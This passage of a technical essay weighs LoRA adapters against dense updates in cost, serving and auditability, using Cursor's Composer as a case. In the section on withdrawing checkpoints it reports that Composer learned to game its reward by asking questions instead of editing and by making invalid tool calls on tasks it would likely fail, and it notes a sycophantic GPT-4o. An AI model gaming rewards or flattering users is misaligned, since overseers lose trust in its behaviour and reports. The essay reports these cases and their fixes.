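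A company moving to a new base model could transfer separately trained adapters one at a time and keep them separable. If the adapters were trained on top of one another, transferring their combined behaviour to one new adapter would be simpler, but the company could then no longer remove individual updates.

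## What do adapters and dense updates cost to train and serve?

Retraining two years of weekly adapters takes 104 training runs, each somewhat cheaper than full fine-tuning. But serving a model (running it to answer requests) can cost far more than training it. The difference in serving cost between adapters and dense updates depends mainly on how many versions of the model the company runs.

### Computation in training

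Most of the computation in training consists of multiplying vectors by matrices. For one token and one N by N matrix W, full fine-tuning has three steps, each with N² multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition):

1. The forward pass computes Wx.
2. The backward pass multiplies the gradient for the output by Wᵀ, which gives the gradient for the layer before.
3. The backward pass also computes the gradient for W itself.

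The total is 3N². LoRA skips the third step because W is frozen. It still needs the second, since adapters in earlier layers learn from the gradient that passes back through W. The adapter's own matrices have NR weights each, where R is the rank, and they go through all three steps, which adds 6NR. Thinking Machines therefore puts LoRA's total at 2N² + 6NR. Compared with full fine-tuning, that is

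(2N² + 6NR) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2R/N

At a width of 4,096, a LoRA training step needs 67% as much computation as a full fine-tuning step when the rank is 16, 73% when it is 128 and 79% when it is 256. The saving would disappear at about rank 683. It also disappears if a low-rank adapter needs about one and a half times as many steps as full fine-tuning, as the rank-8 adapter did in Huang and colleagues' test of logical proofs.

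Measured savings vary widely. Fireworks AI reports that full fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-9B took 8.6% more active training compute than a rank-128 adapter. The formula would give 37% at a width of 4,096. It leaves out the part of attention that compares positions in the text, which takes the same compute with both methods. GPUs also handle very narrow matrices inefficiently. Fireworks counted only the time spent updating weights, not start-up, saving or testing.

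By contrast, throughput figures in *HELLoRA* (2026) imply that LoRA trained about twice as fast as full fine-tuning on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. The saving was larger than the formula gives, probably because full fine-tuning must maintain optimiser data for all the model's experts (separate MLP blocks), even though each token uses only a few of them.

### Memory in training

LoRA saves much more memory than computation. Li and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that full fine-tuning takes about 16 gigabytes of GPU memory per billion weights, or 16 bytes per weight. Commonly, the weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each. The other 12 hold a more precise copy of the weight and the optimiser's two running averages of past gradients.

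Full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or about 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. With LoRA, the frozen weights need 2 bytes each, or 14 gigabytes. The adapter's parameters still need 16 bytes each, which adds 0.64 gigabytes for a rank-16 adapter with 40 million parameters and about 10 gigabytes for a rank-256 adapter. Both methods also store intermediate results from the forward pass, so the relative saving is smaller in practice, especially with long texts. For GPT-3, LoRA reduced the memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which is the size of the frozen weights alone.

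Thinking Machines notes that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many GPUs as running the same model, while LoRA training can take only slightly more. A company can therefore use LoRA to train a model on machines that could not hold the optimiser data for full fine-tuning. This does not make training ten times cheaper, because the smaller number of GPUs has to work for longer.

### Why reinforcement learning narrows the saving

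In reinforcement learning, the model has to write its answers before it can learn from them. Writing uses only forward passes, so freezing the base weights does not make it faster. If answers take up a share g of the total time and LoRA cuts the remaining work to a fraction c, the run takes

g + (1 − g)c

of the time that full fine-tuning takes. Suppose that 70% of the time goes into writing answers and c is 0.67. LoRA then takes 90% as long, so a saving of one third on the training step becomes a saving of one tenth on the whole run. The memory saving remains.

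### Serving many adapters from one base model

The simplest way to serve several fine-tuned models is to load each one onto its own GPU. Adapters allow a cheaper method, which Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Punica*, developed for LoRA:

1. The server collects waiting requests into one batch, even if they need different adapters.
2. At each matrix, it multiplies the vectors from all the requests by W in a single operation.
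3. For each request, it computes a small correction with that request's own A and B and adds it to the output from W.
4. After the last layer, every request has its next token, and the server starts again.

The second step takes the most time, and sharing it across requests saves much of that time. To produce a token, a GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the calculations. It can then use those weights for many requests at once. On short texts, increasing the batch from 1 request to 32 lengthened each step only from 11 to 13 milliseconds. On longer texts, the time doubled from 17 to 34 milliseconds.

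With rank-16 adapters on Llama-2-7B, Punica produced 1,044 tokens per second, whether the requests all used one adapter or each used a different one. vLLM, a widely used serving program, produced 1,140 running the base model without adapters. Throughput was therefore roughly 8% lower with adapters, although the comparison is between two different programs. Loading a new adapter from main memory took about 2 milliseconds.

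*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to thousands of adapters by storing them in main memory and copying only those in use to the GPU. On one GPU, a 7-billion-weight Llama model handled 8.05 requests per second with 5 rank-8 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Five separately merged models on the same GPU handled 2.04. In another test, merging was faster with one adapter but slower with more than two, because the server had to keep switching between them.

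### Slower results with larger adapters

Recent measurements show much higher overheads. Li and Voigt (2026), in *LoRAForge*, tested 50 published adapters for Qwen3-4B on SGLang, another common serving program. Throughput fell 35%, from 662 tokens per second for the base model alone to 427 with adapters. In a second test, with two models and 85 adapters on one device using vLLM, throughput fell 54%, from 531 tokens per second without adapters to 243 with them.

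The base model had an advantage in both tests, because the server was given the exact length of each answer in advance and could plan its memory use better. The machines were also overloaded. But a poor implementation of LoRA is unlikely to explain the slowdown on SGLang, because Li and Voigt used SGLang's default adapter code, which, according to the project, improves latency by 20 to 80% over the basic version.

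The size of the adapters is a more likely cause. They had ranks of 16 to 128, and all 50 together held 5.9 billion parameters, about 1.5 times as many as the base model. When adapters do not all fit in GPU memory, the server has to keep loading and discarding them. In a separate test on an Nvidia GH200, giving the server enough memory for all 85 adapters raised throughput by 53%.

Reducing the rank after training can recover some of the speed. Li and Voigt kept only the strongest directions of each adapter, about a twelfth of the parameters, and wrote new code for the smaller matrices because standard code pads them to a fixed size. Throughput on the SGLang test rose to 562 tokens per second, 85% of the base model's. The average score on the adapters' tasks fell only from 70.2 to 69.4, but one adapter lost 19 points. In a controlled comparison, the smaller adapters alone raised throughput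 by 5 to 8%, and the smaller adapters with the new code raised it by 23 to 28%.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Adapters for mixture-of-experts models can be very large because each expert usually gets its own A and B matrices. The table gives the sizes that *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports for rank-64 adapters. The first two models have no experts.

| Model | Experts per layer | Base model (GB) | One adapter (GB) | Adapters that fit in 100 GB |
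|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | – | 16 | 0.21 | 474 |
| Llama3 70B | – | 140 | 1.05 | 95 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 94 | 1.69 | 59 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 128 | 60 | 6.18 | 16 |

The Qwen3 adapter is 10% of the size of its base model, while the Llama3 8B adapter is about 1%. Thinking Machines gives each expert a lower rank by dividing the rank by the number of experts that each token uses. This Qwen3 model uses eight per token, so the same method would shrink its adapter to roughly 0.8 gigabytes.

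Mixture-of-experts models also make the calculation harder to organise. In *Efficiently serve dozens of fine-tuned models with vLLM on Amazon SageMaker AI*, Robinson, Saupe and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division explain that each expert needs four additional matrix operations, and that the server has to match every token to both its experts and its adapter. Their first version took ten times as long as the base model to produce the first token, because the software recompiled part of its code for every new prompt length.

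Fixing this and tuning the code raised the output of GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, from about 26 to 171 tokens per second with eight adapters loaded. The base model's output speed was not reported, so the remaining overhead is unknown. Another solution is to put the adapters on separate GPUs that several copies of the base model share. InfiniLoRA, which does this, handled about three times as many requests within its time limits as a server with the same total number of GPUs that kept adapters on the same GPUs as the base model.

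### What providers charge

Fireworks AI used a price of $10 per hour for a B200, a recent Nvidia GPU, when it compared training costs. It lists the B200 at $13.00 per hour and the older H100 at $8.00, with the same rates for training and serving. The 8.6% difference in training compute does not depend on the price.

The company argues that serving matters more, because a fully fine-tuned model needs its own deployment while many adapters can share one. Both the argument and the figures come from a seller. Adapters also have a fixed cost because, according to Fireworks AI's help pages, they too require a dedicated deployment. On that deployment, the customer can either merge one adapter into the base model or serve up to 100 unmerged adapters.

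Together AI charges $5.49 per hour for an H100 and $9.29 for a B200 on its dedicated service, which accepts custom models. Tinker, the training service from Thinking Machines, offers LoRA but not full fine-tuning.

### Twenty small models or one large one

The following example compares a company that runs twenty specialised models with one that runs a single popular model. It assumes that:

- each model fits on one H100, which costs $8.00 per hour and runs for 730 hours a month;
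- each specialised model would keep its own GPU busy 2% of the time, with requests spread evenly through the day;
- serving twenty adapters together cuts throughput by 35%, as in the SGLang test;
- the popular model keeps 100 GPUs fully busy;
- serving one unmerged adapter cuts throughput by 8.4%, as in the Punica test.

| Case | Type of update | GPUs | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty specialised models | Dense | 20 | $116,800 |
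| Twenty specialised models | Adapters sharing a base | 1 | $5,840 |
| One popular model | Dense | 100 | $584,000 |
| One popular model | Adapter, merged | 100 | $584,000 |
| One popular model | Adapter, unmerged | 110 | $642,400 |

The twenty models together need 40% of one GPU, or 62% after the slowdown from adapters. With dense updates, the company pays for twenty GPUs that are almost always idle. Training costs hardly affect the result. Fireworks puts its three-task training run at $91.79 on its pay-per-token service. Even if full fine-tuning cost that much more per model, the one-time difference for all twenty would be about $1,800.

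Suppose each dense model has its own GPU and uses a fraction u of its capacity, while adapters sharing GPUs run at a fraction s of the dense speed. Then n dense models need n GPUs, and n adapters need about nu/s. Sharing is cheaper when u is less than s. With s at 0.65, that means sharing is cheaper if each dense model would keep its GPU less than about 65% busy.

A company can save money by switching off idle dense models. Fireworks stops an idle deployment after an hour by default. If each of the twenty dense models were busy for only two hours a day, the company would pay for three hours per model, including the idle hour before shutdown, for a total of $14,600 a month. That is still two and a half times the $5,840 cost of running one shared GPU all day for the adapters, and the first user of each session would wait for the model to load. If all twenty specialised models were busy during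 the same two hours, the adapters would need eight GPUs for three hours a day, which would also cost $5,840 a month.

The advantage comes from sharing the base model, so it does not strictly require LoRA. Compressed dense updates can also share a base model, but they need special software.

The popular model gains nothing from sharing machines, because a dense version already fills its own. A merged adapter runs at the same speed as the dense version, while an unmerged one costs about 10% more to serve in this example. The company can still keep updates separate for less than that by storing the original base and the adapter files and running a merged copy. To remove an update, it builds a new merged copy without it.

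Merging matters more as updates accumulate. If the company applied 104 rank-16 adapters to every request on a 7-billion-weight model without merging them, the server would have to read about 60% more weights for each token than with a merged copy.

### Sending new weights to the machines

After each update, the company has to copy the new weights to every machine that serves the model. Chen and colleagues tested InfiniLoRA on machines that could move nearly 50 gigabytes per second from main memory to a GPU. At that speed, copying the 140 gigabytes of Llama3 70B over one connection takes 2.8 seconds, while copying a rank-64 adapter takes about 0.02 seconds. The difference is smaller for Qwen3 30B-A3B, where the model takes 1.2 seconds and the adapter takes 0.12.

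For a weekly update, the few seconds it takes to copy a dense model to each machine hardly matter, and a much slower network would still be fast enough. Replacing the old model is harder, because the machine must either hold both versions in memory during the change or stop serving for a while. It can load an adapter while it continues to answer other requests.

Transfer time matters more in reinforcement learning if separate machines generate the answers, because those machines need the latest weights after every training step. Over 10,400 steps, the length of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, sending a 70-billion-weight model at 50 gigabytes per second would take about 8 hours, compared with less than 4 minutes for a rank-64 adapter. If each step otherwise lasted a minute, sending the full weights would lengthen the run by about 5%.

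A company with a heavily used model can send each machine only the small adapter file and still serve the model at full speed. Each machine keeps the original base model in main memory and merges the adapter with it.

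## Which kind of update will companies choose?

Sharing a base model saves a lot of money for a provider that runs many lightly used custom models, but almost none for a developer with one busy model. That developer needs another reason to accept an adapter's limits. The best-documented example of such a developer is Cursor, the maker of a widely used AI coding tool, which has described how it trains its Composer models and keeps updating them from users' reactions.

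### How Cursor trains Composer

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes training in two stages, starting from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion weights. In the first stage, Cursor continued pretraining on a large mix of data that was mostly code, then finished with a short period of supervised training. In the second, it used reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks. According to the report, reinforcement learning updated "the full parameter set", so the update was dense. Nothing in the report's account of the first stage suggests an adapter. Composer 2.5 was trained the same way, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

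The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in Cursor's own tests of the two models.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 |

Kimi's developer reports 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual using its own testing software, so the real gain there may be under one point. The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' coding sessions. The scores don't show how much of the training's gains an adapter would have missed.

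A smaller experiment in the report suggests that Composer would have performed worse if Cursor had trained it with an adapter. Cursor's team continued pretraining a 30-billion-weight Qwen model with three different amounts of computation, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. Versions that predicted code better after pretraining earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning. Adapters have fallen furthest behind full fine-tuning when learning from large amounts of unfamiliar text. If an adapter had left Composer worse at predicting code, that weakness would probably have carried over into reinforcement learning.

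Reinforcement learning itself may also have needed more capacity than it did in the experiments where rank-1 adapters were enough. Cursor found that training raised both the average score and the best score among several attempts at one problem, and interprets this as a sign that the model could reach more correct solutions than before. But the best score also rises when a model finds a rare solution more often. If the chance of success per attempt goes from 1% to 10%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts goes from 8% to 57%, even though the model could already solve the problem. Cursor's result therefore doesn't settle whether the training needed more capacity than an adapter has.

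Forgetting also matters less to Cursor than to most developers. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI argue that a model's weights have finite capacity, and that using all of it for software engineering makes the model better and cheaper to run. A dense update can overwrite abilities that a coding tool never uses, while an adapter has to leave them in place. This is a good argument if the base model lacked spare capacity, but the benchmark scores don't show that it did.

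### A new checkpoint every five hours

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor goes on training a model that is already in use. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and turns their reactions into rewards.
2. The training program uses these rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
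3. Cursor runs the new checkpoint on a set of tests, including CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint to users.

A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. This speed keeps the training data on-policy, because users are reacting to the model in training or one very close to it.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. With the improved version, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses were 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, and it is unclear whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. Part of the training reward came from the model's edits, so the first measure is close to what the training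 was designed to improve. Still, these reactions from real users suggest that frequent updates have commercial value. The test compared versions of Composer, not methods of updating it, so an adapter trained on the same reactions might have done as well.

### Catching and withdrawing a bad checkpoint

The tests before release are Cursor's main protection, but they don't catch everything. At one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Jackson and colleagues noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward. They write that the model would otherwise have made far fewer edits. In another case, the training program discarded any example in which a tool call (a request to run a command or read a file) was invalid. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail,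 which avoided a low reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Slow changes are hard to catch by comparing each checkpoint with the one before. Suppose a flaw in the reward makes the model edit code 1% less often after each cycle. After a week of 34 cycles, the model would make 29% fewer edits, though no single test would show much. Comparing every checkpoint with a fixed older one would reveal the decline, and a company can do that with either kind of update.

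Jackson and colleagues do not explain how Cursor withdraws a checkpoint that users already have. In the case of the clarifying questions, they describe correcting the reward, not returning to older weights. Going back should still be possible, because a company can keep the checkpoints it releases. Cursor already saved the model's weights at individual steps while training Composer 2 so that it could resume after a failure. At 16 bits per weight, a week of checkpoints of a model this size would take about 70 terabytes.

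If Cursor found a fault after two days and returned to an older checkpoint, it would lose about ten cycles of training. It could not easily reuse the data from those cycles, because users had been reacting to later versions of the model, and Jackson and colleagues expect such off-policy data to make training harder. But new reactions arrive all the time, so the company could probably make up the loss in about two days.

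### Would adapters help Cursor?

Training a separate adapter for each cycle would not let Cursor remove one faulty update cleanly. Each new adapter would depend on the earlier ones, because the reactions used to train it come from a model that already contains every earlier update. At rank 16, Cursor would also reach the limit of 256 adapters for a matrix 4,096 wide in 53 days, compared with almost five years with weekly updates.

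Cursor could instead train one adapter continuously on top of a fixed dense model. The adapter would probably have enough capacity. If a cycle uses 2 billion tokens, an average interaction has 10,000 tokens and each reaction supplies as much as 10 bits, a year of cycles supplies about 3.5 billion bits. A rank-64 adapter on the 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model could hold about 6 billion bits, and an adapter of the same rank on a trillion-weight model should hold more. Cursor could detach the adapter to undo everything the model had learned from users since the last dense version, but reloading the saved dense version would do the same, so the adapter adds little.

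Cursor has also reduced one practical advantage of adapters, which is that their small size makes them easier to send between machines. During reinforcement learning, it sends only the changes to the weights since the previous training step. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, each update compresses to a few gigabytes, even though all trillion weights can change. That is about the size of a rank-64 adapter for the much smaller Qwen3 model.

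### What a small lead is worth

In a crowded market, a developer may care more about a point or two of quality than about being able to detach an update. The table shows some results Cursor published in mid-2026 for a later version of its benchmark. The words after the model names are effort settings, which control how long a model works on a task.

| Model | Score (%) | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
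| Fable 5 Max | 72.9 | $18.02 |
| GPT-5.5 Extra High | 64.3 | $4.37 |
| Opus 4.8 Max | 63.8 | $7.59 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2 | $0.55 |
| GPT-5.5 High | 62.6 | $3.59 |
| Opus 4.8 Extra High | 62.1 | $6.14 |

Composer 2.5 was ninth in the full list. If an adapter had cost it two points, it would have been twelfth at best.

The prices weaken this argument, because GPT-5.5 at its Extra High setting cost about eight times as much per task for one more point. Customers who choose Composer because it is cheap might not notice a two-point loss. A merged adapter runs at the same speed as a dense update, so the price need not change either. But Cursor would risk lower quality for very little benefit, and a competitor could avoid that risk by using dense updates.

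Cheaper training also matters less to Cursor than it did. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, which Cursor (2026) said gives it access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs. The published accounts of Composer's training describe earlier practice, which may have changed. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 30 November that the product is now called Grok Build.

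### Providers with many customers

A training provider has the opposite incentives. Its customers usually want a narrow skill, supply modest amounts of data and use their models only part of the time, so serving them from a shared base saves the provider money.

Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service offers only LoRA, with a default rank of 32, even for models with more than a trillion weights. *One Year of Tinker* (Thinking Machines Lab, October 2026) reports that the service began with 14 models and has since added more than 20. The company has cut prices after making its software more efficient, partly with code written specially for LoRA.

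The same post says that some business customers have trained models that beat the leading general models at their own tasks. If so, adapters are good enough for some valuable commercial work, though full fine-tuning might have done better. Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest in LoRA's success.

Fireworks AI sells both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and advises customers to start with LoRA on a narrow task that they can test. In earlier work with the Kimi K3 model, it found LoRA effective for limited objectives and concluded that broad or entirely new ones were a stronger reason to try full fine-tuning. Customers can switch between the two without rebuilding their training code. The company therefore doesn't have to predict which method will prevail, and it still earns money from customers who move beyond adapters. It also ran the machines that generated Composer 2's answers during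 reinforcement learning, so it supports full updates to a trillion-weight model as well as small adapters.

Together AI offers managed jobs for supervised training and for learning from pairs of better and worse answers. *Together Post-Training* introduces a service that lets customers write their own training procedures, including reinforcement learning, for open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. The company's dedicated machines accept custom models, so it can also earn money from customers who need a whole machine for a dense update.

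These companies' products are good evidence about which updates are cheap to provide, but weak evidence about how a developer should update its own main model. Cursor could have a use for both adapters and dense updates. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If Cursor had to run hundreds of these, sharing a base would become attractive, and it could put a small adapter for each organisation on top of a dense main model.

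That arrangement would conflict with the five-hour cycle. An adapter can lose accuracy when its base model changes, and Cursor would be changing the base almost five times a day. It would have to keep retesting the adapters or give these customers a base that changes less often.

### Do leading laboratories avoid adapters?

Kazakov and Javat write that leading laboratories use full fine-tuning by default because they assume that learning to reason requires changes in many directions. Their only citation is a 2025 report by DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of R1, which cannot establish what other laboratories do. Composer 2 is a second documented case of dense reinforcement learning, but it comes from a company that specialises in one product.

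Thinking Machines isn't a third example, even though it sells only adapters to customers and trained every weight of its own main model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* describes this model, which was released in July 2026, has 975 billion weights and was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens. A developer that starts from random weights has to train them all because it has no trained base to freeze. Sebastian Raschka's notes on Inkling describe one optimiser for the large matrices and another for the remaining weights, which is consistent with training every weight but doesn't reveal how the company will update the model in future.

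Test scores can't show which kind of update a company used either. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coding company Cognition used reinforcement learning to improve Kimi K2.7, a model that had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning. Its score on FrontierCode, Cognition's own test, rose from 30.1% to 42.3%. A gain that large explains why companies pay for long training runs, but either kind of update could in principle have produced it.

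There is little public evidence about how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic update their main models. They plausibly use mostly dense updates, for reasons that have little to do with how many directions reasoning needs. A laboratory that pretrains large models already has the machines and software to train every weight, so the memory that LoRA saves matters less to it. Sharing one base model across adapters would also save it little on its most popular models. If these are the real reasons, the laboratories' practice is weak evidence about whether adapters would work.

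### Who gains from separable updates?

For the developer, the main benefit of adapters is being able to undo a mistake. Saved checkpoints already provide most of this benefit, as they did when OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Adapters offer more when several teams work on one model at once. If each team trains its adapter independently, the company can withdraw one team's work and keep the rest.

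Customers may also want their updates kept separate from other customers' updates. A business that trains a model on confidential records has good reason to keep what the model learned in a file that the provider never uses for anyone else's requests. A provider can promise this more easily with adapters than with one dense model trained on every customer's data.

An outside overseer, such as a regulator or an independent auditor, can gain more from adapters than the developer does, because a fixed base model makes each update easier to examine. But the developer bears any loss of capability, while much of the benefit goes to others. Without a rule or pressure from customers, developers will probably make updates less separable from the base model than overseers would like.

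Frequent updates would still be hard to oversee if they were separable. A new checkpoint every five hours means about 1,750 a year, and an auditor who needs a week for each could examine only 52, whether or not they were stored as adapters. The auditor could not safely skip the rest even if each adapter were small, because even a very small adapter can change a model's behaviour substantially.

Overseers could ask for a permanent record of every dense change, which would burden developers less than adapters would. Cursor already computes compressed differences during training. If the difference between two released checkpoints took 5 gigabytes, a year of them would take about 9 terabytes, or little more than four full copies of a trillion-weight model. The real figure could be higher, because several training steps together might compress less well than one. With such a record, an auditor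 could reconstruct any released version and find out when a behaviour first appeared, but the company could not use it to remove one old change cleanly.

### Forecasts: what could change the choice?

Over the next few years, companies will most likely use dense updates for developers' main models and adapters for most customers' versions of them. This forecast is based on the companies' incentives, and there is too little evidence about the largest laboratories to make it very precise.

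Better evidence alone would probably not change developers' behaviour. Suppose someone trained a trillion-weight model on the same code with adapters and with full fine-tuning, tuned each method properly and found a gap of less than half a point. A developer with one main model would still gain little by switching to adapters. The result would matter more to regulators, who could then require separable updates without asking companies to give up much capability. If the gap were five points, companies would lose far more capability under such a rule and would have a strong reason to resist it.

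Changes in price could push providers toward either kind of update. If GPUs became more expensive, idle copies of dense models would cost more to keep, which would favor adapters. If serving software could run many compressed dense updates on one base model as cheaply as it runs adapters, providers could offer full fine-tuning to small customers too. Those updates would also be separable from the base, so overseers would lose only the limit that low rank puts on each change.

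Regulation is the most likely reason for a developer to change how it updates its main model. A regulator might require a new review after every full fine-tune but accept a shorter one for a removable adapter on an approved base model. A company that releases several versions a day could not wait for a full review each time, so it would have to slow down or use adapters. The shorter review would still need to test the base model and adapter together. A requirement to remove the effects of particular training data would also favour adapters, if the company had trained them independently from the start.
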